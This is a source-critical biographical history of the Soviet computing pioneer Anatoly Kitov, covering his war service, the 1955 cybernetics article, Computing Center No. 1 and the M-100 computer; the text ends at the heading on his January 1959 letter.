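# Anatoly Kitov (1920–2005): from artillery officer to pioneer of Soviet military computing

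## Who was Anatoly Kitov, and how did an artillery officer come to computers?

Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov (1920–2005) was a Soviet artillery officer who became one of his country's first computer specialists. In May 1954 he organised the Defense Ministry's Computing Center No. 1, and he wrote the first draft of the 1955 article that made cybernetics respectable in the Soviet Union. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations; the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. Outside Russia, Kitov is known mostly for the events of 1959, when he proposed a national network of computing centres for both the army and the economy to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and lost his post. The network would carry an automated management system (ASU in Russian), the Soviet term for a computer system that collects and processes the information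 needed to run an enterprise, ministry or economy.

### The sources

Most published work about Kitov comes from his colleagues and family. His son Vladimir, who teaches computing in Moscow, has written or edited much of it, often with Valery Shilov, who writes on the history of computing. Any Kitov named below as a co-author is Vladimir.

The most reliable source on Kitov is his personnel file. *Anatoly I. Kitov* (Kitov and Shilov, 2016) quotes nine reports that his commanders and academy superiors wrote between 1944 and 1950, before anyone had a reason to present him as a pioneer. Even these need some care, because they contain obligatory phrases about devotion to the party, and the three from June 1945 read like recommendations for a place at a military academy.

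*Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*, a 720-page collection by Shilov and Kitov (2021), adds later service papers, a 1951 autobiography, many of Kitov's own articles, an interview he gave to the newspaper *Komputerra* in 1996, and memoirs by colleagues. Vladimir Tuchkov, a poet and novelist, wrote its long opening biography, which describes battle scenes in close detail and without references. In their foreword, the two editors complain that relatives of famous computer people tend to replace documents with myth, a warning that can fairly be applied to their own book.

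Historians from outside this circle include Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters in the United States and Aleksei Kuteinikov in Russia, though Kuteinikov has published Kitov's letters jointly with Shilov. They focus on cybernetics and the network proposals. The personnel reports are almost the only source for checking the family's account of Kitov's life before 1952.

### From Tashkent to the front

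Kitov grew up in Tashkent. His father, an accountant who had served as a junior officer in the White army, had moved the family there from Samara. In 1939 Kitov entered the physics and mathematics faculty of the university in Tashkent. About two months later, in November, the army called him up with the other first-year students. He served as a private in rifle regiments at Gomel and Grodno, then in a sapper battalion in Lithuania.

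The family credits his father, Ivan, with getting him out of the infantry. Ivan travelled to Moscow, talked his way into a meeting with Kliment Voroshilov, the people's commissar of defence, and argued that the army was wasting a gifted mathematician. Tuchkov dates the journey to June 1940, but Semyon Timoshenko had replaced Voroshilov as commissar in May, so either the month or the title must be wrong. Kitov entered a Leningrad school for anti-aircraft officers that July and trained on the instruments that batteries used to locate their targets.

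The school released his class early, at the end of June 1941, and Kitov joined the Southern Front near Krivoy Rog as a junior lieutenant. He commanded a searchlight platoon, which lit up enemy aircraft at night, and then taught himself gunnery. In September 1944 his superiors called him the best gun-platoon commander in the 286th Separate Anti-Aircraft Battalion and noted that he had gone on to command a battery of light guns. At the beginning of 1945 they wrote that he had retrained in combat conditions, learning the firing rules, guns and instruments of both medium and light batteries.

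That is hard to reconcile with the best-known story about his war. According to Tuchkov, Kitov was already a battery commander in the summer of 1942, when he took over a battalion from a sick captain and held a bridge over the Seversky Donets for almost three days while dive bombers destroyed three of the battalion's four batteries. In this account, a German pilot gave him a thumbs-up in passing. Kitov's superiors then recommended him for the Order of Lenin, but the papers were lost in the retreat. Something like this may well have happened, since retreating armies did lose papers. But the passages that Kitov and Shilov quote praise his courage in general terms and do not mention a bridge, and the 1944 report treats command of a battery as a step up from command of a platoon.

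Kitov's only documented technical achievement from these years is a small one. In June 1945 his superiors recorded that he had submitted a proposal in 1943 on correcting the fuse for the delay of the shot. Medium anti-aircraft shells carried time fuses. The crew set the fuse before loading, and the shell burst after that number of seconds whether or not an aircraft was near. If the crew needs *d* seconds after taking a reading of the target to set the fuse, load and fire, and the shell then flies for *T* seconds, the aircraft moves for *d* + *T* seconds between the reading and the burst. The crew must therefore set the fuse for the flight time to that later position. If they leave out *d*, the shell bursts at the wrong distance. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers half a kilometre during a five-second delay.

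Kitov, Muzychkin and Nedelkin (2025), in *Born to be first*, call this his first invention, which seems reasonable. It was a correction within an established procedure, and his superiors did not record whether the army adopted it. Other retellings exaggerate it. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Full biography of Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* says he proposed a new method of anti-aircraft fire, and Tuchkov explains the method as aiming at the place where the aircraft is going to be, which gunners had been doing since the First World War. Tuchkov is right, though, that Wiener spent part of the same war on the mathematics of anti-aircraft prediction.

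### The Dzerzhinsky Academy

Kitov kept up his mathematics between engagements. His family still has a notebook with "Mathematical analysis", the year 1944 and the names of two towns, Jasło and Sambor, on its first page. His superiors confirmed in June 1945 that he had worked through the first year of a university physics and mathematics course on his own, and they recommended him for engineering studies.

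That August he passed the entrance examinations for the Dzerzhinsky Artillery Academy in Moscow, and a few days later he passed all its first-year examinations. He started in the second year, at the faculty of rocket weapons. The mathematicians who taught there included Lazar Lyusternik and Aleksei Lyapunov, later his ally in the campaign for cybernetics. According to *Biography*, edited by O. Kitova, the academy also let its students attend Andrei Kolmogorov's lectures at Moscow State University.

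His report for 1946 describes him as "an exceptionally able officer" who had taken exams in two serious theoretical subjects on one day without time set aside to prepare. His superiors nominated him for a Stalin stipend, a grant for outstanding students. In 1947 they considered him capable of independent research and noted that he was studying two foreign languages.

The tone of the reports changed in August 1948, when Kitov's superiors wrote that he had neglected his duties as secretary of his year's party bureau, ignored the party organisation's reprimands and not been re-elected by his fellow members. They said he was ambitious, disliked fair criticism and considered himself infallible, and that he tended to go around his superiors when arranging personal matters. Kitov and Shilov dismiss all this as party demagogy. They explain the last complaint with a family story in which Kitov's wife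 Galina, seven months pregnant, went straight to the head of the academy about their housing and got a five-square-metre room in a communal flat. The story makes the complaint look petty but not false, and eleven years later Kitov went over his superiors' heads to Khrushchev about a much larger matter. The appendix to the 2021 collection reproduces the other eight early reports but omits this one, although the volume reprints the article that quotes it.

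Three other things from the academy years recur in every biography.

The rocket cannon is the best documented. Kitov held author's certificate No. 10666 for it, with a priority date of 19 April 1949 and an issue date of 18 April 1950. An author's certificate was the Soviet counterpart of a patent, but it left the use of the invention to the state. Two of his 1949 papers, one on the ballistics of rockets fired from a closed barrel and one on combining gun and rocket propulsion, suggest what sort of weapon he had in mind. His biographers say the Defense Ministry included the cannon in a report to Stalin on promising new weapons, but they cite no document for this and do not mention any cannon being built.

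Kitov probably played a modest part in the work on the R-1, the first Soviet ballistic missile. Sergei Korolev's team was reproducing the German V-2 from captured documents and needed people who could read them. Kitov knew German and ballistics. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes him as a temporary translator on the team, while Tuchkov makes his work sound more like engineering. The quoted passages from Kitov's academy reports do not mention the R-1, perhaps because the project was secret.

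Kitov certainly won the gold medal. The final report of 18 February 1950 awarded it to him along with a diploma with honours, and the academy put his name on the wall of its assembly hall. His superiors still called him ambitious, though they took credit for improving him, and said he was poor at technical drawing because he had skipped the normal course. They recommended him for research or for "military acceptance" at a research institute, and it was military acceptance that led him into computing.

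### From missile ballistics to computers

As a medallist, Kitov could choose his posting within the Defense Ministry. He went to the Academy of Artillery Sciences, a research body separate from the Dzerzhinsky Academy, as one of three scientific assistants to its president, Marshal Nikolai Voronov. He then became the ministry's representative at SKB-245, the secret Moscow design bureau that was developing the Strela, the first Soviet computer built in series. Such representatives monitored suppliers' work for the armed forces and decided whether to accept the product. Kitov and colleagues date the appointment to 1951; Kitov and Shilov give 1951 on one page and 1952 on another. *Biography* treats it as the decisive step in his career, which seems right, because very few Soviet officers could watch a computer being developed from the inside. Kitov also read Wiener in the bureau's restricted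 library.

He came to the machines with a problem that needed them. External ballistics deals with the flight of a projectile once it has left the launcher, and for a long-range missile no simple formula gives the path. The missile grows lighter as it burns fuel. Air resistance depends on its speed and on the density of the air, which falls with height, and over a long enough range gravity and the curvature of the Earth matter too. The only general method is to work in small steps. From the forces at time *t* one finds the acceleration *a*, and from that the velocity and position a short interval Δ*t* later:

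*v*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ *v*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ *x*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)Δ*t*

After each step, the forces have changed and the calculation starts again. Practical methods are more refined but follow the same pattern. One trajectory can take many hundreds of steps, and a firing table needs many trajectories for different ranges and weather. This work is slow and tedious by hand, but its repetitiveness suits a computer. The United States Army had ordered ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1943 for artillery tables of this kind. The Strela would perform about 2,000 operations a second.

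Kitov's dissertation, "Programming of problems in the external ballistics of long-range missiles", turned such calculations into sequences that a machine could follow. Programming languages did not yet exist, so a programmer had to break the mathematics down into single machine instructions and decide where in memory to store each number. He defended the work in 1952 at NII-4, the ministry's rocket research institute outside Moscow, and became a candidate of technical sciences, roughly equivalent to a doctorate. The ballistics professor Yakov Shapiro supervised him more or less as a formality, since programming was not Shapiro's subject.

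Vladimir Kitov and colleagues call it the first Soviet dissertation on programming. A chronology in Shilov and Kitov's collection lists the next comparable one, by I. S. Mukhin, under 1953. Vladimir Kitov also co-wrote the chronology, so it is hardly independent confirmation, but the claim is specific enough that an earlier dissertation would refute it.

Kitov also lectured on computers and programming to officers at the Dzerzhinsky Academy in 1951–52, around the time the computer designers Sergei Lebedev and Bashir Rameev began teaching courses at two Moscow engineering institutes. In 1953 the academy's journal published Kitov's thirty-page survey of the uses of electronic computers.

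Early that year the ministry sent Kitov, still a major, to the institute where Lebedev's team was testing the BESM, a fast computer for the Academy of Sciences. I. M. Lisovsky, a veteran of the institute quoted by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, remembered Kitov writing a user manual while he helped test and adjust the machine. Colleagues considered the manual third-rate work. They changed their minds when visitors complained that the machine had no documentation and Mstislav Keldysh, whose mathematicians were using it, was able to show them Kitov's manual.

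Lisovsky also remembered Kitov as head of the computer department at the Dzerzhinsky Academy, but sources disagree about where that department began. Kitov founded it in 1952, and it was arguably the first of its kind in the country. The museum, *Biography* and Shilov's short reference entry, *Kitov Anatoliy Ivanovich*, place it at the Dzerzhinsky Academy from the start. The 2021 collection that Shilov co-edited and the 2025 book place its founding at the Academy of Artillery Sciences. Mironov, a programmer who joined the staff in July 1954, gives the fullest account in *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*. He writes that the department belonged to the Academy of Artillery Sciences until that academy closed in the summer of 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, and then moved with Kitov to the Dzerzhinsky Academy.

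None of these writers quotes an order or a personnel document on this point, so the evidence is only testimony. Mironov's version is still better because it also explains the other one. People who first met the department after the move would naturally have associated it with its new location, and the two academies' names are easy to confuse. By the spring of 1954 the department had about forty people, most of them officers, and they became the core of Computing Center No. 1.

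## How did Kitov find Wiener's Cybernetics, and what did he do with it?

### The restricted library

Kitov told the newspaper *Komputerra* in November 1996 that he had come across Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1952, in the restricted library of SKB-245. He described the find as routine, since he was the Defense Ministry's representative at the bureau and took an interest in everything to do with computers. The book had reached the Soviet Union through special channels and carried a secrecy stamp. Kitov thought there were only a handful of copies in the country.

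The interview, reprinted in Shilov and Kitov's collection, is the main account in Anatoly Kitov's own words, though he gave it more than forty years after the events. Other accounts are slightly more dramatic. Mironov dates the reading to 1951 and raises the classification on the stamp to "top secret". Vladimir Kitov and Shilov write that Kitov needed written permission from Marshal Voronov. This may well be true, but Kitov was one of Voronov's assistants, so the permission may not have been hard to get.

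The book contained no military secrets, and anyone in New York could buy it. SKB-245 kept it from outsiders partly because the whole bureau was secret. But public libraries were also moving it to "special storage", the closed stacks for politically undesirable books, for ideological reasons. Dmitri Pospelov explains them in the opening essay of Pospelov and Fet's *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia* (1998). Wiener believed that the same principles of control apply to organisms, machines and societies, while Soviet philosophers taught that one cannot reduce higher forms of matter to lower ones. Kitov said more bluntly in the interview that the Soviet Union already had a universal science, dialectical and historical materialism.

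Because of these restrictions, the people best placed to read Wiener worked in closed institutes, and many of them were in the military. Pospelov thinks this is the main reason military men led the early cybernetics movement.

Kitov was probably not the only person at SKB-245 who read Cybernetics. Yu. A. Shreider, who worked there, remembered a 1949 Russian translation by an elderly staff translator who had turned the text into nonsense. A. V. Shileiko claimed that the bureau's staff studied the book in a party-run seminar and took a test on it. Shilov reasonably rejects Shileiko's story, since no party organisation would have tested people on a science that the newspapers were denouncing. He suspects that Shileiko was remembering a seminar from the late 1950s and dated it several years too early. Shreider's memory is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, Kitov stood out less for finding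 the book than for wanting to defend it in public.

### What the newspapers were printing

In May 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed Wiener, and the idea of using computers to process economic information, in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a newspaper for the intelligentsia. He did not use the word "cybernetics". On 5 April 1952 the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky attacked cybernetics by name in the same newspaper, calling it a "science" of obscurantists. Later articles had titles such as "Cybernetics, an American pseudoscience" and "The science of modern slave-owners". Kitov recalled critics charging that cybernetics equated people with automata and robbed workers of the prospect of economic liberation. In 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* gave the official view that cybernetics was a reactionary pseudoscience, useful to those preparing a new world war.

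Loren Graham, an American historian of Soviet science, thought that only three or four articles had attacked cybernetics directly. Shilov, in an essay in the 2021 collection, counts at least nine, though a stricter count would leave out Agapov's article and give eight. He adds that the number matters less than it seems. Soviet readers took an article in a central publication as an instruction unless the editors had marked it as a contribution to a discussion, so a few articles were enough, and too many might have made people curious.

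Shilov and Gerovitch disagree about how the articles came about. Gerovitch thinks that the later authors took Yaroshevsky's article as a signal and acted on it. Shilov believes that someone in authority commissioned the whole series. He points out that two magazines and a medical newspaper attacked cybernetics in the summer of 1952, so close together that the authors must have submitted their articles at almost the same time. He also notes that none of the authors was a natural scientist and that several had taken part in earlier campaigns, and he says that some had ties to the security services.

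I would expect an order from above to leave some trace, and Shilov cites none.

His dates do not settle the matter either. The first of the magazines went to press eleven weeks after Yaroshevsky's article, and the philosopher Bernard Bykhovsky had to write only three pages for it. Shilov calls two further attacks in 1953 simultaneous, but one appeared in a June issue and the other in the autumn. Bykhovsky had lost his post in 1944 after the party criticised his work, so he might have followed a signal without waiting for an instruction. Krushanov (2021), in *On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*, goes further than Gerovitch and proposes revising the whole idea that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics.

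Shilov is more convincing when he calls the campaign preventive. Nobody in the country yet called himself a cyberneticist, so, unlike in genetics, there were no laboratories to close and nobody to arrest. An officer who defended the subject in 1952 would still have risked his career.

### From the draft to the journal

Kitov told the interviewer that he first took his thoughts about Wiener to Lyapunov, his former teacher. Lyapunov agreed with him and advised him to write an article explaining cybernetics, which Kitov wrote in the same restricted library. Lyapunov then suggested bringing in Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician and academician who had worked on the atomic bomb. They visited Sobolev at his dacha in Zvenigorod, where he read the article and agreed to sign it as a co-author.

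Kitov and Lyapunov next went to *Voprosy Filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy), the party's main philosophical journal, which had printed one of the harshest attacks on cybernetics. To Kitov's surprise, the editors hardly argued and only wanted the Central Committee's permission. Committee officials said that attitudes to cybernetics had to change, but gradually, and that the two men should give some public lectures first. Kitov remembered the officials as being from the science department, but the Russian Virtual Computer Museum names the ideology department, as do Vladimir Kitov and Shilov.

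Modest Gaaze-Rapoport, another graduate of the artillery academy, described a stage that Kitov left out. Members of a philosophy of science seminar at NII-5, a military research institute, decided to hear three talks on what might be worth keeping in cybernetics. The speakers were Kitov, Igor Poletaev and Gaaze-Rapoport. In the version the museum quotes, Kitov brought a rather long article, Lyapunov later added a couple of pages, and Sobolev agreed to sign the result.

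The museum dates this seminar to the spring of 1953 and Kitov's draft to 1952. But in the passage that Vladimir Kitov and Shilov quote, Gaaze-Rapoport places the seminar in the second half of 1954 and says Kitov wrote his text while preparing for it. The difference matters because Stalin died in March 1953, and defending cybernetics was much less dangerous afterwards.

Kitov probably wrote something in 1952, since he remembered working on it at SKB-245, and by the second half of 1954 he was running Computing Center No. 1. For the seminar, Gaaze-Rapoport's date looks better than the museum's. The museum gives no source, whereas Gaaze-Rapoport, according to Pospelov and Fet, filled dozens of large notebooks with everything that concerned cybernetics. A seminar in late 1954 would also fit Kitov's recollection that the lectures took a year, although Vladimir Kitov and Shilov say they ran for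 two years from the middle of 1953.

The lectures certainly took place. Volodymyr Korolyuk, then a graduate student in Moscow, remembered Kitov in uniform addressing a packed hall at Moscow State University in the spring of 1954. He thought the talk had immediately settled the dispute over cybernetics, but it cannot have done so that year, because the university's own journal printed another attack on the subject in its first issue of 1955. Lyapunov's son-in-law, Nikolai Vorontsov, described a similar meeting at the university in the spring of 1955. People expected opponents to speak, but none did. Korolyuk and Vorontsov may have been remembering the same meeting.

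The date of Kitov's best-known lecture, at the House of Scientists in Leningrad, is also uncertain. His biographers give it as 27 December 1954, relying on a letter to Lyapunov from the physiologist P. I. Gulyaev. Gulyaev described people standing in the aisles and the corridor, many questions and long applause, and wrote that the lecture had dispelled the fear surrounding cybernetics. But Vladimir Kitov and Shilov date the letter 30 December 1955, and Gulyaev would hardly have waited a year to report the event, so one of the two years must be wrong. Gulyaev also mentioned that local newspapers were already printing articles on cybernetics, which fits late 1955 slightly better. If the lecture took place then, it came after publication and could not have helped bring it about.

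"The Main Features of Cybernetics" appeared in the July–August 1955 issue (no. 4) of *Voprosy Filosofii*. Kitov compared the response to a dam breaking. In November he published another article, on technical cybernetics, in the popular magazine *Radio*. A Russian edition of Wiener's book came out in 1958.

### What the article argued

Within a year, a Czech journal of mathematics and physics printed a translation of the paper by Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Lyapunov, titled *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956). The paper divides cybernetics into information theory, the theory of computing machines and the theory of automatic control.

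Information theory gets the most mathematics. If a source can send *n* equally likely messages, each message carries this much information:

*I* = log₂ *n*

The unit is the bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The logarithm keeps the measure in proportion to the equipment. Ten relays with two positions each can store any of 1,024 messages, and log₂ 1,024 is 10. When some messages are likelier than others, the authors use their probabilities *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ to calculate the entropy:

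*H* = −(*P*₁ log₂ *P*₁ + *P*₂ log₂ *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ log₂ *P*ₙ)

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is before the message arrives. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 because its result is easier to predict. To account for noise, the authors measure the quality of information by the probability of receiving it correctly, and explain that one can improve quality only by sending less information. For example, repeating every message three times protects it against errors but takes three times as long.

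Soviet publishers were printing this mathematics even while the press was attacking cybernetics. Sobolev and colleagues cite a 1953 paper on entropy by the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin and a Russian translation, from the same year, of the work in which Claude Shannon founded information theory.

In the part on control, the authors describe a loop in which a regulator sends signals to the object it controls and receives feedback on the object's actual state. In the simplest case, the regulator measures how far the object has strayed from its required state and sends a correction in proportion to the error. The signals need very little energy; a telephone call, for example, can stop a factory. The authors find the same arrangement in the body, where the brain sends signals to the muscles and receives others about their position, and where similar loops regulate temperature and blood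 pressure.

The part on computers is closest to Kitov's own work. A computer stores its program as numbers in the same memory as its data, so it can choose its next step according to an earlier result and alter its own instructions. The authors conclude from this that a machine can judge its results by given criteria and work out part of its further program itself. They call such processes self-organising and compare them with the brain's work on logical problems, since both can be reduced to long chains of yes-or-no choices. The comparison is loose, but they limit it to logical problems and say that computers perform functions of human thought only in their simplest forms.

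Their main argument for cybernetics is that it brings separate sciences together. Physiologists and engineers had been studying feedback without taking much notice of one another. Their paper compares information with energy, a concept that had allowed physicists to discard imaginary substances such as phlogiston and see nature from a single point of view. It also answers a more moderate objection, that the new theory should keep to communications engineering because wider generalisations would cause confusion. The reply is that feedback and entropy had already proved useful in several fields, and that one could not ignore such regularities.

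They mostly avoid philosophy until the end, where they accuse foreign reactionaries of exploiting cybernetics to make workers feel replaceable, and add that under socialism automation makes work easier and more productive. This let them accept the science and blame capitalists for its misuse.

### Who wrote it

Gaaze-Rapoport is the best witness for Kitov as the main author, because he had spoken on the same subject at the same seminar and could have claimed a share in the article, but did not. Kitov's interview supports him. The museum presents Lyapunov and Sobolev largely as famous names that a young officer needed to get into print, but Kitov said that Lyapunov suggested both writing the article and approaching Sobolev.

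Yakov Fet and Lyapunov's daughter Natalya credit Lyapunov with the decisive role in the struggle for cybernetics (Lyapunova and Fet, 2001, *Aleksei Andreevich Lyapunov*). Their judgement is about the campaign as a whole, which he could have led without drafting the article.

Much of the published text may come from the lectures, Lyapunov's as well as Kitov's. In their first footnote, Sobolev and colleagues say they took account of discussions after their talks at Moscow State University and several institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and they thank eight people by name, including Poletaev and Gaaze-Rapoport. They also cite a paper by Khinchin from 1953 and a popular article by Gulyaev from January 1955, which they cite on feedback in living organisms. The printed article therefore contains material from after 1952, and it may owe more to later revision than the story of a couple of added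 pages suggests.

The order of the names does not show who wrote what. Sobolev comes first, presumably because he was the academician, and Kitov and Lyapunov follow in alphabetical order. Kitov's draft would be much better evidence, but Shilov and Kitov reprint only the published article. It is fair to say that Kitov wrote the first version and that Lyapunov was involved from the start, but it is not known how much of the final text is Lyapunov's.

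The philosopher Ernst Kolman also claimed a leading part in rehabilitating cybernetics. He defended it in a lecture at the party's Academy of Social Sciences in November 1954, and his article in *Voprosy Filosofii* began on the page where the other one ended. The Czech journal also translated it (Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*). In memoirs published in 1982, Kolman wrote that he had complained to a Central Committee secretary, Pyotr Pospelov, about libraries locking away foreign scientific works, and that the works of Wiener, Einstein and others soon became available again.

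Kolman's own account is the only evidence connecting his letter with that decision. Shilov notes that Kolman had told the story in 1978 without mentioning any letter, and that he wrongly attributed Yaroshevsky's article to a journalist called Agranovsky. Gaaze-Rapoport wrote that Kitov's text had served as a basis for Kolman's article. Still, Kolman answered the philosophers by quoting Marxist authorities, as they did, which the other three had avoided. The editors of a party journal may have found that as reassuring as the equations.

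## What did Kitov do at Computing Center No. 1, and why did he lose his post?

### Building a staff

Two orders in April 1954 set up the centre, according to Tuchkov's biography in Shilov and Kitov's collection. One formed military unit 01168, the only name staff could use publicly. The other made Kitov its acting head from 1 May. He was 33 and had been a lieutenant-colonel for less than half a year, although the post called for a general.

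The ministry soon put older men above him. Mironov remembered a Colonel Maisky, who knew nothing about computers, and then a General Berezin, who wisely left the science to Kitov, inspected the soldiers' boots and fed the pigeons. Kitov stayed on as first deputy and deputy for science. Some accounts mention only his appointment as head, but he signed his January 1959 letter to Khrushchev as deputy head for scientific work.

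About twenty officers came with Kitov from his old department. He found others at the Dzerzhinsky Academy. In 1952 and 1953 the government had drafted about a thousand of the best final-year students from technical institutes and sent them there for eighteen months to become rocket officers. Vladimir Isaev, one of these students, wrote that Kitov picked twelve, starting with three who had taken a secret course on computers under Lebedev. Mironov, another recruit, had his real interview when Kitov sat down beside him at his desk and went through his program until long after everyone else had gone home. The staff eventually numbered about a thousand, including, by Tuchkov's count, some 160 programmers and 40 mathematicians.

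Kitov also trained the center's staff. He taught programming himself, and Artem Nechaev, who had worked on the Strela at SKB-245, taught computer design. The programmers also studied university mathematics. Lyusternik lectured on the calculus of variations, Lyapunov on set theory, and Nikolai Krinitsky, Kitov's friend and co-author, on functions of a complex variable. The programmers had a book of exercises in which they had to write the shortest possible program for each problem. Newcomers who beat a model answer immediately rose in their colleagues' esteem. Writing short programs was a useful skill because the Strela's memory held only 2,048 numbers of 43 binary digits each, about 11 kilobytes in all.

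### What the Strela computed

The centre's Strela, the sixth of seven built, arrived at the beginning of 1956 and took up more than 400 square metres. Until then the programmers had borrowed time on the first two machines, which belonged to the Academy of Sciences' applied mathematicians and to an institute that designed air-defence missiles. The centre also had an analogue computer, the Integral, which represented quantities by electrical signals instead of digits. It solved differential equations quickly, but Tuchkov puts the error of such machines at 3 to 5 per cent, which is 30 to 50 kilometres on a missile range of 1,000 kilometres.

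Most of the work was calculation for customers. The programmers agreed on the exact terms of each problem with the customer, wrote and tested a program, and delivered the results with documentation. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum lists the General Staff, military intelligence, the ground forces and the supply services among the customers. Missile ballistics was a speciality. If each step of a trajectory needed 200 operations, the Strela could compute a 1,000-step trajectory in less than two minutes.

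NII-4, the rocket institute where Kitov had defended his dissertation, had no computer of its own until 1959, so its engineers came to use the center's Strela, usually at night. Isaev, who was in charge of a shift on the Strela, says the machine broke down less often then and the work was easier to keep secret. A duty officer once noticed a car outside with an odd rectangular antenna, but it drove off before anyone could question the driver. After that, military traffic patrols watched the approaches during the most secret calculations. Konstantin Feoktistov, a spacecraft designer and later a cosmonaut, was a regular visitor and worked on the orbit of the first satellite.

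The centre certainly did calculations for the space programme. Its veterans and their admirers also claim that it computed the orbits of all the early satellites and of the first four manned flights. Isaev says that no other organisation in the country could have done such work, but the Academy's applied mathematicians had a Strela before the centre did. He also concedes that secrecy makes the full extent of the centre's contribution hard to judge. Kitov had been gone for most of a year when Yuri Gagarin made the first manned flight in April 1961, so at most he had built the organisation that did the calculations for it.

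Kitov's centre was probably the first Soviet organisation founded as a computing centre. It was founded a year or more before those of the Academy of Sciences and Moscow State University, although A. Ya. Prikhodko, who later served at the same institution, writes that the ministry decided in the same half of 1954 to create centres for the navy and the air force too. The founding date does not make it the first place to offer large-scale computing, because it had no Strela for its first year and a half, while other institutes were already computing on theirs.

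### The M-100

Radar gave Kitov a reason to build a computer of his own. A surveillance radar turns steadily and sends out pulses, and the delay before an echo returns gives the distance of the aircraft. Every turn produces a fresh set of echoes, and someone or something has to work out which echo belongs to which aircraft. The centre's programmers did it by extrapolation. If an aircraft was at *x*₁ on one turn and at *x*₂ on the next, then on the turn after that it should be near

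*x*₃ ≈ *x*₂ + (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

and the computer need only look around that point. At 250 metres a second, with a radar that turns once in ten seconds, the aircraft moves 2.5 kilometres between sightings. The arithmetic is easy, but the machine has to repeat it for every target before the radar comes round again.

The Strela was too slow for this. Kitov persuaded General Pokrovsky, who ran the ministry's electronics directorate, to pay for extra staff and parts, and his team built the M-100. Kitov named it after its speed of 100,000 operations a second, fifty times the Strela's.

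Much of the speed came from overlapping the stages of successive instructions. Kitov and three colleagues received an author's certificate for the method, with a priority date of 27 June 1958. The museum gives its name as the fourfold combination of instruction cycles. Suppose that each instruction has four stages and that each stage takes 10 microseconds. Instructions A to E then move through the machine like this:

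| Interval | Fetch instruction | Fetch numbers | Calculate | Store result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | | |
| 2 | B | A | | |
| 3 | C | B | A | |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |
| 5 | E | D | C | B |

The five instructions would take 200 microseconds if run one at a time. With overlap they take 80, which is 40 for A and 10 more for each of the others. In a long program the machine completes an instruction every 10 microseconds, or 100,000 a second instead of 25,000. The gain is smaller when an instruction has to wait for the result of the one just before it. Modern processors use the same principle, now called pipelining.

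The overlap worked because the M-100 kept instructions and numbers in separate memories and could read both at once. The instruction memory consisted of magnetic rings, with wires threaded through them in a pattern that encoded the program. Captain Ivan Fedotov had first tried to build it from capacitors, but electrical interference made that unworkable, so he switched to rings close to the deadline. Correcting a program meant rethreading wires, so the team first tested its programs on a simulated M-100 that ran on the Strela.

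The memory for numbers had two levels. The larger store held 50,000 binary digits, or about 3,100 of the machine's 16-digit numbers. A faster store, made of miniature rings, held a tenth as many and prevented delays in the arithmetic unit. Tuchkov calls it a cache, though he does not explain whether the machine selected its contents automatically, as a modern cache does.

Tuchkov calls the M-100 the fastest tube computer in the world, comparing it with IBM's NORC at 15,000 operations a second, Lebedev's M-20 at 20,000 and the IBM 709 at 50,000. He excludes the IBM 7090, at 300,000, because it used transistors. But the machines he lists were general-purpose computers that worked with much longer numbers, and he leaves out the M-100's nearest counterpart, the AN/FSQ-7, a tube computer that the United States Air Force used for its own radar data from 1958. It executed about 75,000 instructions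 a second and could process two 16-bit numbers with each. However, each M-100 instruction specified two numbers and a place for the result, which could take three instructions on the American machine. Either machine might have been faster, depending on the program.

Mironov, who wrote test programs for the M-100, calls its speed a Soviet record for 1958 but is unsure whether it was also a world record. The evidence supports little beyond that. The centre made only one M-100, which went to a military radio-engineering school in Kiev. A second computer, the transistorised Udar, prepared ballistic missiles for launch and went into series production.

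### Books and information retrieval

Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who was then deputy defence minister, heard Kitov speak on computers and cybernetics. Berg then telephoned a publisher and told Kitov to write a book. The result, *Electronic Digital Machines*, was Kitov's first book and came out in 1956. It described the hardware, then programming, then what Kitov called non-arithmetical uses, including translation, planning and the control of production.

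Lyusternik and three other mathematicians had published a book on programming in 1952, so Kitov's was not the first Soviet book on the subject, although his biographers call it the first on computers and programming. Kitov's book covered more topics and was read abroad. John Carr of the University of Michigan wrote in 1958 that it gave perhaps the most complete account of programming then available. The Chinese translations of it and of a later book by Kitov and Krinitsky had a combined print run of 24,000 copies.

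*Electronic Digital Machines and Programming*, which Kitov wrote with Krinitsky, followed in 1959. The Ministry of Higher Education approved the 600-page book for university teaching, and its two editions, in 1959 and 1961, totaled 140,000 copies. For many Soviet students it was the main book on computers, and it arguably had more influence than the M-100, which few people were allowed to know about.

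By then Kitov had decided that the centre should stop designing computers, because industry had more money and people and quickly adopted the centre's best ideas. He moved staff to information retrieval, which meant storing documents and facts so that a machine could find them again. Some designers grumbled because they had just learned to build computers and now had to work on something much vaguer. Military intelligence became the main customer.

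Storing text took a lot of memory, and Kitov's doctoral student Gerold Belonogov found a way to reduce it. If each letter takes 8 binary digits, an average Russian word of seven letters takes 56. Belonogov instead gave every word a single code of 20 binary digits, which cut the text to about a third of its length and still let the machine search it directly. Twenty digits provide 1,048,576 codes, enough for a dictionary of 150,000 words with their various endings. His laboratory also worked on machine translation, which the ministry considered a fantasy and would not fund, so the laboratory reported the work as information retrieval.

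### The letter of January 1959

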